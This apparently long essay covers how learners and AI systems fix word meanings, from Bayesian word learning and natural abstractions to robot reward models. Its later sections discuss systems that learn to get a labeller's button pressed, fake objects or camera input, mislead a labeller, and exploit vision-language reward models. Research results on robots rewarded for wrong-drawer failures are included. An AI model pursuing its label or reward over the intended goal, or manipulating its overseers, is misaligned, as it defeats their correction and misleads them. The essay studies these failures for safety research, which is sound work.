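Learners may not acquire such assumptions just by seeing enough examples. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) tested a model that learned from sequences. The model memorised the examples but did not form the more general assumptions that would have let it extend the pattern to new words. This result applies only to the experiment's training conditions. The model might have formed those assumptions with more varied data, images, feedback from other speakers or a different built-in structure.

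### Three dalmatians

Even after ruling out dog parts and horses, the child still has to choose between "dalmatian", "dog" and "animal". Xu and Tenenbaum explain the choice with *Bayesian inference*, a method for updating the probabilities of rival hypotheses as evidence arrives. Each candidate meaning *h* starts with a *prior* probability *p*(*h*), which reflects how plausible it was before the child saw any examples. After she sees the examples *X*, its probability is proportional to

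*p*(*h*) × *p*(*X* | *h*).

The second term is the *likelihood*, the probability of seeing those examples if *h* is the meaning. Suppose the examples are drawn at random from the things the word applies to. If there are *K* such things, the chance of drawing any particular one is 1/*K*, and the chance of a particular series of *n* draws is (1/*K*)*ⁿ*. A meaning that excludes any of the examples has a likelihood of zero.

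Take a world with 100 dogs, 10 of them dalmatians, and a new word, "fep".

| Dalmatians called "fep" | Likelihood if it means "dalmatian" | Likelihood if it means "dog" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 1/100 | 10 to 1 |
| 2 | 1/100 | 1/10,000 | 100 to 1 |
| 3 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1,000 to 1 |

Three dalmatians do not contradict "dog". But if "fep" meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three examples were dalmatians. (The calculation allows the same dog to turn up twice. If it can't, the last ratio is about 1,350 to 1.)

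The prior still matters. Suppose the child starts out thinking "dog" is 20 times as likely as "dalmatian", because people more often use words for kinds at that middle level. After one dalmatian, "dog" is still twice as likely, so she would give a terrier about a 67% chance of being a fep. After three, "dalmatian" is 50 times as likely, and the terrier's chance falls to about 2%.

Xu and Tenenbaum found a similar change in 22 adults, who learned made-up words from photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. After one example, such as a dalmatian, the adults applied the word to 76% of the other things in the same middle-level category, such as other breeds of dog. After three examples of the same narrow kind, such as three dalmatians, they applied it to 16%. After three more varied examples, such as three breeds of dog, they applied it to 91%. Children aged three and four also narrowed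 the word's meaning after three similar examples.

But people may not be doing anything like this calculation. Spencer, Perone and colleagues found that people narrowed the meaning only when they saw the similar examples together. Even six examples did not have this effect when shown one after another. They attribute the effect to attention, memory and visual comparison. Xu and Tenenbaum do not claim that the mind calculates explicit probabilities, but their model does not explain why seeing the same dogs one after another would weaken the effect.

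#### Which assumptions do the work?

The factor of 10 for each dalmatian comes entirely from the assumption of random sampling. If someone had deliberately picked dogs resembling the first one, they would all have been dalmatians whichever meaning was right, so the later examples would favour neither meaning. Xu and Tenenbaum tested this in another experiment with children and adults. Learners restricted the word to a narrow kind of object when the experimenter chose three similar objects of that kind and named them, but applied it more broadly when they chose the second and third objects themselves and the experimenter confirmed their choices. The examples were essentially the same in both cases, but the learners took account of how they were chosen.

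Image collections are not random samples of the things they show. ImageNet's photographs came from search engines, and people mostly photograph strawberries that look good. A learner that treated the pictures as random samples might exclude green, squashed and half-eaten strawberries from the meaning of "strawberry". A learner that assumed nothing about how the pictures were chosen would avoid this mistake, but the examples could not help it choose between a broad meaning and a narrow one if both fitted them all.

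The list of candidates matters at least as much. Suppose a learner considers every possible set of objects and starts by thinking them all equally likely. After three different dalmatians, the set containing only those three has a likelihood of 1/27, compared with 1/1,000 for "dalmatian". The learner should then prefer "these three dogs" by 37 to 1 and never apply the word to anything new. A set containing those three dalmatians and seven cats has ten members, just like "dalmatian", so it has the same likelihood and only the prior can rule it out.

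Random sampling is also a slow way to exclude rare things from a word's meaning. If a town contains 1,000 strawberries and 10 perfect plastic copies, each real strawberry sampled favours the meaning "strawberry" over "strawberry or copy" by only 1.01 to 1. After 100 real strawberries and no copies, the ratio is 2.7 to 1.

### Do different learners find the same concepts?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that learners may not need to be given a good list of candidates. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he hypothesises that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same high-level concepts that people use, because the world's structure makes those concepts useful. The slides for his *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* define an *abstraction* as a summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. For example, a strawberry's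 kind, weight and ripeness matter to the person who buys it next week, but the position of each molecule does not.

Kaj Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015) discussed a similar idea, that there may be one best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task. He pointed out that people and machines would share concepts only if the same organisation suited both brain cells and digital computers, and if the human brain had evolved to use something close to it. He thought the first condition was probably not literally true.

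#### When one learner's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when such agreement is guaranteed. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, or *latent*, but they may use quite different ones. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

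- *Mediation*: once she knows Λ, neither part gives her any further information about the other. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: she can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas, which anyone can measure from any large enough portion of the gas. A rougher example is a field planted with a single variety of strawberry. You can identify the variety from either half of the field. Once you know it, looking at one half tells you nothing more about the other, apart from the effects of soil and weather.

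If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob could use to explain the connection. This is because both halves of the field reveal the variety, so the variety is part of what they have in common. Bob's latent has to account for everything the halves have in common, so it must determine the variety.

The converse also holds. Bob could use a complete description of either the left half or the right half as his latent. If Alice wants a guarantee that her concept follows from whichever latent he uses, each half must determine the concept by itself, which is the redundancy condition.

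The theorem still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where a fair coin flip has one bit. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, on average, about which side came up more often.

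Wentworth and Lorell present their work as a response to Quine, and it explains how learners with different internal models could understand each other. But their theorem assumes that the learners make the same predictions, so it does not apply to someone who thinks emeralds are grue and therefore expects blue ones after *t*. Being able to translate between two concepts also does not settle which one a word refers to. Someone who knows that a rabbit is present can infer that an undetached rabbit part is present, and vice versa, so each concept translates perfectly into the other. Some parts of the world have no natural latent connecting them, and where one does exist, the learners still have to find out which word goes with it.

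#### What the evidence supports

Apart from the matches between text and image models, some of the best evidence on whether real learners find the same concepts comes from chemistry. Researchers compared models that had learned about molecules from different kinds of description, such as strings of symbols and the positions of atoms in space. The models represented small molecules in very similar ways, and models that predict the forces between atoms became more alike as they became more accurate.

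Similarity between models is hard to measure, though. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes a 2026 study in which Maria Brbic and colleagues questioned what the usual similarity scores meant. They found that the relationship between capability and similarity was more complicated than the earlier claim that models become more alike as they become more capable. Critics quoted in *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions* were unsure whether Wentworth's theoretical work had brought major empirical tests much closer.

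*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, offers a weaker explanation of the same evidence. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both had to swim fast, but squid, which have no backbone, evolved a different shape. Learners may likewise form similar concepts when they have similar data, tasks and limits, and different ones when any of these differ.

The essay's main example is image recognition. Ordinary classifiers label photographs of apples as people would, but an almost invisible change to the picture can make one label an apple "toaster" with high confidence. Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers to give consistent labels for the same picture at several resolutions. After that, changing the label required changes to the picture that people could understand. For example, a picture of an elephant altered to be classified as a dinosaur showed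 a green animal with spikes. Combining the data with a suitable design came much closer to producing a human-like concept of an elephant than the data alone had.

This is a serious problem for a machine that searches for the most strawberry-like object it can find. Two concepts may both cover every strawberry in a shop but differ on which possible object is the most strawberry-like. The classifier results show that agreement on ordinary examples is weak evidence of a shared concept. They do not refute Wentworth's hypothesis, since better learners might converge more fully.

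#### Yudkowsky's doubt

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts part of the hypothesis. In a 2024 exchange with Wentworth, he said he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less agreement on concepts about actions, and least on what he calls *reflective* concepts, such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. An AI without anything like human effort might sort problems by which of seven methods worked on them, and have no category that matched "easy".

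He thinks human values are heavily reflective, and so is *corrigibility*, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. If he is right, we can infer little from agreement about strawberries and electrons about the concepts that matter most for safety.

Wentworth agrees that an AI would not use "easy to understand" as people do. But he thinks it may need some version of the concept to predict people, and that researchers might be able to use that version even if the AI did not care about it. He also suspects that corrigibility is less reflective than Yudkowsky's description suggests. The two positions are closer than they seem, because an AI can have an accurate concept of what people find easy, or good, without that concept playing any part in its goals.

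The essay on convergent abstractions also warns that a model's concept of "good" may agree with the human one in nearly every familiar case but differ from it when a powerful system optimises for the model's concept. The chemistry results do little to address this worry, because Yudkowsky expects agreement on things like molecules.

### What a lookup resource needs before it selects one meaning

The most important addition is a learner that already ranks possible meanings roughly as people do. Before it uses the dictionary, it needs to treat "strawberry" as a far better candidate than "strawberry until 2027". Developers influence this ranking through the model's design and the range of its training data. They can't supply it as another dictionary entry, because a sentence such as "prefer natural kinds" helps only a learner that already interprets "natural" and "kind" correctly. Today's models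 have evidently acquired much of the human ranking, since they name most everyday objects as people do.

A lookup resource is much more useful to such a learner. In Xu and Tenenbaum's model, a cue such as "it's a kind of dog" eliminates every meaning that extends beyond dogs. "A strawberry is a kind of fruit" would likewise eliminate "strawberry or plastic copy", as long as the learner's concept of fruit excluded plastic. An example of what the word does not apply to is just as effective. One plastic strawberry labelled "not a strawberry" rules out the broader meaning, whereas 100 real strawberries favoured the narrower one by only 2.7 to 1.

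The learner also needs to know how people chose the examples, so that it does not mistake a photographer's taste for part of the meaning. It needs some connection to the objects, through a camera or honest reports from people, because Putnam's argument applies to any quantity of text. Developers then have to test the learner on cases where the remaining candidate meanings give different answers, such as white strawberries, plastic strawberries and a request for exactly two.

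## The object, its appearance and its label

A test with plastic strawberries works only if the person running it can tell which ones are plastic. If a copy fools her, she labels it "strawberry", and a learner that took the word to mean "whatever she labels a strawberry" appears to have passed. Each labelling mistake she makes is evidence for that meaning over the correct one. A learner may still hold it after ruling out rabbit parts and date-dependent meanings, because it concerns how the examples got their labels.

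### Goals about things and goals about images

Suppose developers want a machine to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its camera. They show it various objects there, and a labeller presses a "yes" button whenever she sees a strawberry. The machine could come away with any of these goal concepts:

- there is a strawberry on the pedestal;
- the camera image looks like a strawberry on a pedestal;
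- the labeller presses "yes".

If the objects are what they seem and the labeller is careful, all three concepts agree on every training example, but they allow different actions afterwards. A machine with the first concept has to find a strawberry. With the second, it could hold a photograph in front of the camera. With the third, it could put out a convincing plastic copy or press the button itself.

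Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, an article on a site about mathematics and AI safety, describes this as the difference between a goal about sense data and a goal about what causes them. The teacher wants to convey that the object near the camera, which is causing the picture, is a strawberry. People almost never want an advanced machine merely to produce a certain pattern of pixels, but pixels are all it receives.

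A machine that receives only images could still have a goal about the objects in them. People receive only light on the retina, yet they want food rather than a photograph of it. The machine needs an internal model that represents the object separately from its image, and a goal that depends on the object. Many systems plausibly have such a model already, but labels that fit both the object and the image can't determine which of them the goal depends on.

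Some robots have goals about images by design. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) trained simulated robots on tasks such as opening a drawer. A vision-language model compared pairs of camera images and judged which was closer to the goal, and a rating system like the one used for chess players ranked the images. The robot earned more reward the closer its current image came to the top-ranked one. It succeeded about 95% of the time on average, compared with about 45% for the best rival method. The goal did no harm here, presumably because the arm could produce an image of an open drawer only by opening the drawer. A machine that could hang a picture of an open drawer in front of its own camera could earn the reward without opening the drawer.

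Arbital proposes a test of whether a learning method gives a system a goal about an object rather than its appearance or label. The system should have a model of what causes what, and be able to learn concepts at any level of that model and fake objects or its own camera input. It passes if it learns a goal about the object and pursues that goal even when it could fake the object or the input. The article calls this a toy problem, but still a pretty difficult one.

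### From the farm to the button

In Yudkowsky's version of the pedestal example, one person chooses the objects and a second person labels them. Each "yes" comes at the end of a chain of causes:

strawberry farm → strawberry → first person carries it to the pedestal → strawberry on the pedestal → labeller sees it → labeller judges that it is a strawberry → labeller presses "yes".

The developers want the machine to learn about the strawberry on the pedestal, but they can indicate it only through the labeller's judgement and her press of the button. Yudkowsky compares the mistake of learning about these signals instead of the strawberry to looking at a pointing finger rather than at what it points to.

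A concept nearer the button in the causal chain predicts the labels better, because each link carries the effects of the earlier ones plus whatever else happened on the way. Suppose the labeller slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Strawberries, farms and her opinion of scarves don't explain that "yes". A learner that tracks pressure on the button predicts it correctly, and to predict such presses, a learner should take account of banana peel on the floor.

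The point can be put more exactly. Let *S* be whether there is a real strawberry on the pedestal, *J* whether the labeller judges that there is, and *B* whether she presses the button. If the strawberry affects the button only through her judgement, then

H(*B* | *J*) ≤ H(*B* | *S*),

where H(*B* | *J*) is the average uncertainty about the press that remains once *J* is known. Someone who knows her judgement gains nothing more from knowing about the strawberry, but someone who knows only about the strawberry still has to allow for her misjudgements. If she never makes any, the two sides are equal.

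An ordinary image classifier can't exploit this, because it receives only pixels and labels and has no concept of a labeller. Yudkowsky therefore expects the problem to appear late. A system could learn something close to "strawberry" while it understands fruit but not people, then switch to the more accurate explanation of the labels once it also understands the labeller. Developers who tested the system before the switch would have seen nothing wrong.

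### A thousand labels

A hypothetical case shows how much a few mistakes can matter. A labeller gives 1,000 labels. Twenty fake strawberries fool her, and five times she presses "yes" by accident when nothing like a strawberry is there. The other 975 labels are correct.

As with the dalmatians, the learner can compare the concepts by their likelihood, here the probability that each gives to the 1,000 labels. Each concept comes with an error rate, the chance that a label contradicts it, and the learner sets that rate to whatever fits best. If a concept gets *k* of the *n* labels wrong, the best-fitting rate is *k*/*n*, and the logarithm of its likelihood is

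*k* ln(*k*/*n*) + (*n* − *k*) ln(1 − *k*/*n*).

The scores are in *nats* because they use natural logarithms. A concept that scores one nat lower than another makes the labels about 2.7 times less probable. The best possible score is zero, which means the concept gave every label a probability of 1.

| Concept | Labels it gets wrong | Fitted error rate | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real strawberry | 25 | 2.5% | −117 nats |
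| Looks real to the labeller | 5 | 0.5% | −31 nats |
| Button pressed | 0 | 0% | 0 nats |

"The camera image looks like a strawberry" would score the same as "looks real to the labeller" if the fakes that fooled her also looked like strawberries on camera. "Button pressed" matches every label because each label is a record of a button press.

The log-likelihood of "real strawberry" is about 85 nats lower than that of "looks real to the labeller" and about 117 nats lower than that of "button pressed". The learner adds each concept's log prior to its log-likelihood, so it will prefer "real strawberry" only if its prior favours that concept over the other two by more than these amounts, which are odds of roughly 10³⁷ to 1 and 10⁵¹ to 1.

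A prior that favours simple concepts could outweigh these odds. One common version halves a concept's prior for every extra bit needed to describe it. In bits, 85 nats is about 123, or 15 characters of plain text, and 117 nats is about 169, or 21 characters. A learner that had to describe the labeller's eyesight and habits from scratch would need far more than that, so it would find "real strawberry" far more probable than "looks real to the labeller".

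But a capable system probably already has a detailed model of people, because it needs one for other purposes. It can describe the rival by combining concepts it already has, perhaps in fewer than 123 bits. A button press is already simple, so a preference for simplicity may not count against it at all. To reject "button pressed", the learner may need a separate preference for causes earlier in the chain.

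More data makes the problem worse, because with 10,000 labels and the same error rates, the gaps would be about 854 and 1,169 nats, while the priors would stay the same.

Better labels help up to a point. If an expert changed the labels on the 20 fakes to "no", "real strawberry" would be wrong on only the five slips, while "looks real to the original labeller" would be wrong on 25 labels, reversing the 85-nat gap between them. However, "looks real to the expert" would also be wrong on only five. The expert's labels could not distinguish that concept from "real strawberry" until a fake fooled the expert, and then they would fit the wrong concept better.

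### Keeping the goal on the strawberry

Yudkowsky discusses several remedies. In one, which he calls *conservatism*, the machine achieves its goal in ways as similar as possible to the examples that earned a "yes". If the strawberries in training always came from one supermarket, the machine would buy the same brand from the same shop. This should rule out building a small robot to press the button, since nothing like that happened in training.

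Conservatism is weaker against ordinary fakes. In the invented case, 20 of the examples that received a "yes" were fakes, so a machine that closely copied those examples might buy another fake from the same supplier. The machine also needs a measure of similarity. A plastic copy looks very like a strawberry but is chemically very different, and choosing which difference matters is much of the original problem. A strict measure would also make the machine less useful, since it might refuse to pick a strawberry from the garden when the shop was closed.

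Another remedy is for the machine to notice the ambiguity and ask whether people meant strawberries or anything people take for strawberries. It can't safely find out by experiment. If it puts a convincing fake on the pedestal, the labeller presses "yes", which seems to confirm that fakes count. If it presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty, the result supports the reading that the goal is to get the button pressed. Both experiments interfere with the signal that was supposed to show what people wanted.

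Yudkowsky suggests that the machine should instead ask in words, or describe an imaginary case in enough detail for the person to understand it. For example, it could ask whether a moulded plastic object that looks exactly like a strawberry would count. If the machine treated each answer as another label, 20 answers of "no" about such objects would leave "real strawberry" and "looks real to the labeller" tied at 25 errors each.

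Asking a person what she means works only if the machine has separate concepts to ask about and describes the difference in words that they both understand the same way. Because the answers come from her, a learner could also explain them all with the concept "what she would call a strawberry after hearing the description". A system with that goal might do better by giving her a misleading description than by finding a strawberry.

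The most direct remedy is for the developers to have the machine learn a simple relation between the button and what is on the pedestal, and to forbid that relation from depending on its model of the labeller or of forces on the button. The machine would then have to treat the 25 awkward labels as errors.

Yudkowsky worries that the forbidden explanation could return in another form. The machine might learn a very complicated description of the object itself, covering the exact shade of red, the spacing of the seeds and how visible a seam is at arm's length. Each item would be a property of the object, but together they would describe what fools this labeller, and would fit the labels better than "strawberry" does. The ban might also hold throughout training and fail later, when a more capable system found a way round it.

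He does not think the problem is impossible to solve. An algorithm might detect when a description of the object starts to include facts about the labeller, or be designed to keep everything it learns about her in one part of its model. Developers might also limit the concept's complexity once the machine had learned it well enough. But they would have to set that limit before knowing which unfamiliar cases would arise, and a concept too simple to imitate the labeller may also be too simple to include white strawberries.

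To test whether any of this works, Yudkowsky proposes experiments with a button that the machine can press and a simulated labeller who makes regular mistakes. The machine would get new ways to manipulate the labeller only after training, to imitate a system that becomes more capable.

### Reward models for robots

Robot developers already face a version of this problem. In reinforcement learning, a robot attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and changes its behaviour to raise the score. Having people score thousands of attempts is slow, so researchers increasingly use a *reward model*, a system that scores how well an outcome meets a goal. It is often a vision-language model that takes the instruction and a video of the attempt as input. The score takes the place of the button. Since the reward model's only evidence of the outcome is the video, an attempt that looks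 right on camera is likely to score well whether or not it succeeded. A *false positive* is a failed attempt that the reward model scores as a success.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two such models to score attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Most collections of robot videos show successes, so the researchers used them to create examples of failure. They cut some videos short and paired others with an instruction that the robot had not carried out. For instance, they used a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot as a failed attempt to clean the pot.

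The larger model's scores were off by 0.67 points on average across 2,831 test examples that people had checked, the lowest error among 22 models. GPT-5 mini was close at 0.69. An average error doesn't distinguish undeserved high scores from undeserved low ones, so it gives no false-positive rate.

True success rose when Lee and colleagues used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks. They ran 20 trials of each.

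| Source of the scores | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for reasoning about physical tasks, misjudged some of the robot's attempts. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut. Asked to describe the video, it reported that the fingers had closed around the handle and that the arm had pulled. It also gave full marks when the monkey was still hanging above the towel, and only 2 out of 5 when the robot opened the drawer. These are perceptual errors that the robot had not learned to cause, although training on such scores would encourage it to repeat whatever it had done.

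### When the score rises and success does not

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of training that improved only the reward model's scores. A simulated robot had to put a nut on a peg, and a vision-language model judged at every step whether the robot had finished. As training went on, the robot collected more reward but never completed the task.

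Figures from expert demonstrations suggest why. With the ordinary task instruction, the model passed 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg and only 0.6% of those in which it was. The robot was therefore more likely to be rewarded for nearly finishing the task than for finishing it. The model's mistake was perceptual, but it shaped the robot's behaviour because training had favoured whatever earned a "yes".

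The proposed remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the reward model unchanged and rewrites its instructions. A second vision-language model receives a few demonstrations, along with examples the reward model misjudged, and proposes new wording. The system keeps the new wording if it works better on the demonstrations. The performance measure gives 100 times as much weight to rejecting failures as to recognising successes.

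In a task of putting a can in a container, rewriting cut the false-positive rate from 26.1% to zero, but the model also recognised fewer true successes, 68.8% instead of 100%. These figures come from the same demonstrations that guided the rewriting, so the model may do worse on new attempts. Robots trained with the new wording still did better at the tasks, with success rates up to 40% higher in one set of simulations. Missed successes seem to slow learning, while false positives teach the robot to do the wrong thing. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the method did about as well as a hand-written test of success.

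Some of the new instructions no longer describe what people wanted. The original instruction for one task was to grasp a cover and close a box with it. One rewritten version is about whether the gripper has lifted the box off the table and whether a green dot is visible on top, and does not mention the cover. Under another rewritten instruction, a mug is in the right place only if there is a green dot near the coffee machine's spout. The dots may be markers that the simulator draws. Robots trained with the instruction about the lifted box did about as well as those trained with other versions, presumably because lifting the box and closing it happened together in that simulation. A more resourceful robot might lift the box without closing it.

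Gumbsch and colleagues also tried RoboReward, but it did not produce useful behaviour in their simulated tasks, even when they changed how they used its scores. They suspect that a model trained on videos of real robots transfers poorly to simulated ones. If so, Lee and colleagues' success rates may not carry over to settings unlike those in the training data.

### The wrong drawer

A rise in true success does not show that a reward model is working as intended. In *CriticHack* (October 2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues had a simulated robot try to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted how often it opened the middle drawer and how often it failed but pulled the upper one further out.

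Their main reward model was Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*Robometer*, 2026) had trained on more than a million videos of robots and people. It learned from both failures and successes by comparing pairs of videos. The training also included videos of the wrong task, for which the correct progress score was zero.

Before further training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed with the upper drawer in 14.1%. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

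| What training rewarded | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward's score | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Actual progress in opening the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The increase of 1.6 points is within the margin of error. A developer who watched only the score and the success rate would have seen both rise with Robometer and would have had no reason to worry.

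A check of Robometer's accuracy would not have helped much either. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer, which is little better than guessing. In a related experiment, Robometer's recommended test for ending an attempt passed 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the successes.

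Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that raises the score while keeping the robot close to its original behaviour. If an outcome *c* originally had probability *p*₀(*c*), its probability after ideal training is

*p*(*c*) = *p*₀(*c*) × E[e^(*r*/*β*) | *c*] / E[e^(*r*/*β*)],

where *r* is the score and *β* sets how strongly training holds the robot to its old behaviour. The top of the fraction is an average over the original attempts that ended in *c*, and the bottom is an average over all of them. When *β* is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all attempts.

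Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, but the average for all attempts was 0.32, because most failures achieved little and scored low. Both scores are above that average, so the formula predicts that both outcomes will become more common. Training can therefore encourage a robot to use the wrong object even when the reward model scores the right one higher.

The researchers applied the same reasoning to another task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block with a second cube nearby. They used Robometer's scores to predict, correctly, which of three arrangements would go wrong. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts in which the robot stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. In the other two, training eliminated the error.

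The effect also appeared on a real robot arm with the drawer task. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of 120 trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer's score, and 10.0% after training on actual progress.

The reward model's error here involves grounding as well as perception. When the instruction named the upper drawer instead, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one, so it responded to "open the drawer" but not to which drawer the instruction named. The robot then learned the behaviour that scored highly because training made that behaviour more frequent, even though the robot had no model of what was scoring it. The experiment therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that learning can favour whatever produces the label, but it doesn't test his prediction about a system that understands its labeller.

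### Which fixes helped

Requiring more confidence from the reward model is an easy improvement. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision-language model's answers with human labels for 40 attempts. When the model answered a plain yes or no, it counted 8 of the 18 failures as successes. Counting an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 80% substantially reduced these false positives. The researchers used this stricter rule to select simulated attempts for training, and the robot's average success rate on five real tasks rose from 46% to 87%, though other parts of their method also contributed.

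A higher threshold works when the model gives its mistakes lower scores than its correct answers. Zakharov and Whiteson's repeated comparisons help when the mistakes are random and average out. Neither is likely to help much with the wrong drawer, since Robometer's scores for it were consistently high.

Luo and colleagues found a fix that worked, which was to put every object the instruction had not named back where it started after each simulated attempt, redraw the video frames, and have Robometer score the redrawn frames. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing, because the new frames showed it in its original position. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on actual progress. Training this way also led to far fewer wrong-drawer failures on the real arm. A simpler rule that gave no reward if any other drawer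 moved did not work, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

The fix requires no human labels for success or failure, but it does require information about which object the instruction names. Robometer lacked this information, which the researchers could supply in the simulation. A household robot would have to identify the object on its own before it could decide what to put back.

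They also propose a check before training. Developers run the untrained robot 120 to 512 times, identify the wrong-object failures, and see whether the reward model scores them above the attempts they would replace. A person could label that many attempts by hand, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training.

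That person must still be able to recognise the failures. Someone watching a video can see that the robot has opened the wrong drawer, but a good plastic strawberry would fool both her and the reward model. To catch the fake, the developers would need evidence that the video doesn't contain, such as the object's weight, its smell or what it looks like cut open.

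## What the words mean and what the speaker meant

A robot that could weigh, smell and cut open every strawberry it found would never mistake a plastic one for a real one. It could still bring the wrong one, because a stage manager who wants a plastic strawberry and a cook who wants a real one may use the same sentence to ask for it.

### How a hearer works out the rest

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of the difference between what a speaker means and what her words mean. The meaning of a sentence depends on the conventions of the language, whoever says it. Grice argued in 1957 that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends to produce some effect in a hearer, such as a belief or an action, partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. A cook who tells a robot "get me a strawberry" intends it to fetch one because it recognises that she wants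 it to. If she just leaves a recipe open on the counter and hopes that somebody notices, she has not asked for a strawberry, even if someone brings her one.

In lectures he gave in 1967, Grice explained how hearers work out what a speaker means beyond the literal meaning of the words. People in a conversation usually share some purpose, and they expect each other to say as much as that purpose requires and no more, to say what they believe is true, and to be relevant and clear. He called this the *cooperative principle*. In his example, a driver beside her stranded car says that she is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The words of the reply don't mean that the garage is open, but the reply would be useless if the passer-by thought it was shut, so the driver concludes that he thinks it is open. Grice called a conclusion of this kind an *implicature*.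 The passer-by could cancel the implicature without contradicting himself by adding "but it may be closed", which shows that it was not part of what his sentence meant.

The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this sort of reasoning into a calculation in 2012. Suppose a red strawberry, a white strawberry and a red mug are on a table, and someone who may use only one word says "red". A dictionary gives no reason to prefer the red strawberry to the mug. But speakers tend to choose words that fit fewer objects, and the model assumes that they choose each word in proportion to 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of objects it fits. "Mug" fits one object and "red" fits two, so a speaker who wanted the mug would say "red" only a third of the time. "Strawberry" and "red" fit two each, so a speaker who wanted the red strawberry would say "red" half the time. If she was equally likely to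 want either object, then

P(red strawberry | "red") = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60%.

The hearer has learned something from the word the speaker could have used and didn't.

### Three people ask for a strawberry

The same kind of calculation applies to a whole request. The probability that a speaker has a certain intention, given her words and the situation, is proportional to

P(words | intention, situation) × P(intention | situation).

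The first term is about how people express what they want, and a dictionary can help with it. The second is about what people in that situation tend to want.

| Speaker | Situation | What she probably wants | What would not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Finishing a dessert | A ripe, clean, edible fruit | A plastic one, or a green one |
| Botanist | Preparing a class on plant anatomy | An intact specimen, perhaps the whole plant | A fruit that somebody has hulled and sliced |
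| Stage manager | Ten minutes before a performance | The plastic one from the props table | A fresh one that stains the costumes |

The robot could learn from a good dictionary that "strawberry" can refer to the plant as well as the fruit, which might help with the botanist but not much with the stage manager. Suppose people in her position want the prop 19 times out of 20, and would say "get me a strawberry" whichever one they wanted. The first term is then the same for both intentions, so the robot's 95% confidence that she wants the plastic one should come entirely from the situation. A stagehand who spoke perfect English but didn't know that a play was about to start would probably bring her a real one.

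### The wish in the burning building

People rarely notice how much they leave unsaid, because listeners usually fill it in correctly. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a case with no listener to do this. Someone in a wheelchair is outside a burning building with their mother trapped inside. They have an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't take instructions in English, so they use a photograph to pick out their mother's body, and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air and far from the centre, which fits what they specified.

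If the user rules out explosions, the mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The device also has a button for users who regret their wish, and it avoids outcomes in which anybody presses it. So when the user reaches for the button after the explosion, a burning beam crushes them before they can press it.

An English version of the wish would not have been much safer if the device had taken it literally. An explosion that blew the speaker's mother out of the building would satisfy "Get my mother out of the building". The speaker took for granted that she would survive without burns or broken bones, and that the rescue would not traumatise her, as it might if a giant purple monster carried her out. The speaker also assumed that she would be brought out before the fire had burned down, that she would go on seeing her family rather than end up on a desert island,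 and that no other innocent person would die in exchange. No dictionary entry for "get", "mother", "out" or "building" contains any of these conditions.

Some of what the speaker left out can't be written as a condition, because it concerns how much one thing matters compared with another. Yudkowsky thinks it would clearly be acceptable for the family dog to die if that saved the mother, though it would be better if the dog lived. He then asks harder questions, such as whether such trade-offs change if she has a terminal illness and eighteen months to live. A dictionary could define every word in these questions without helping to answer them.

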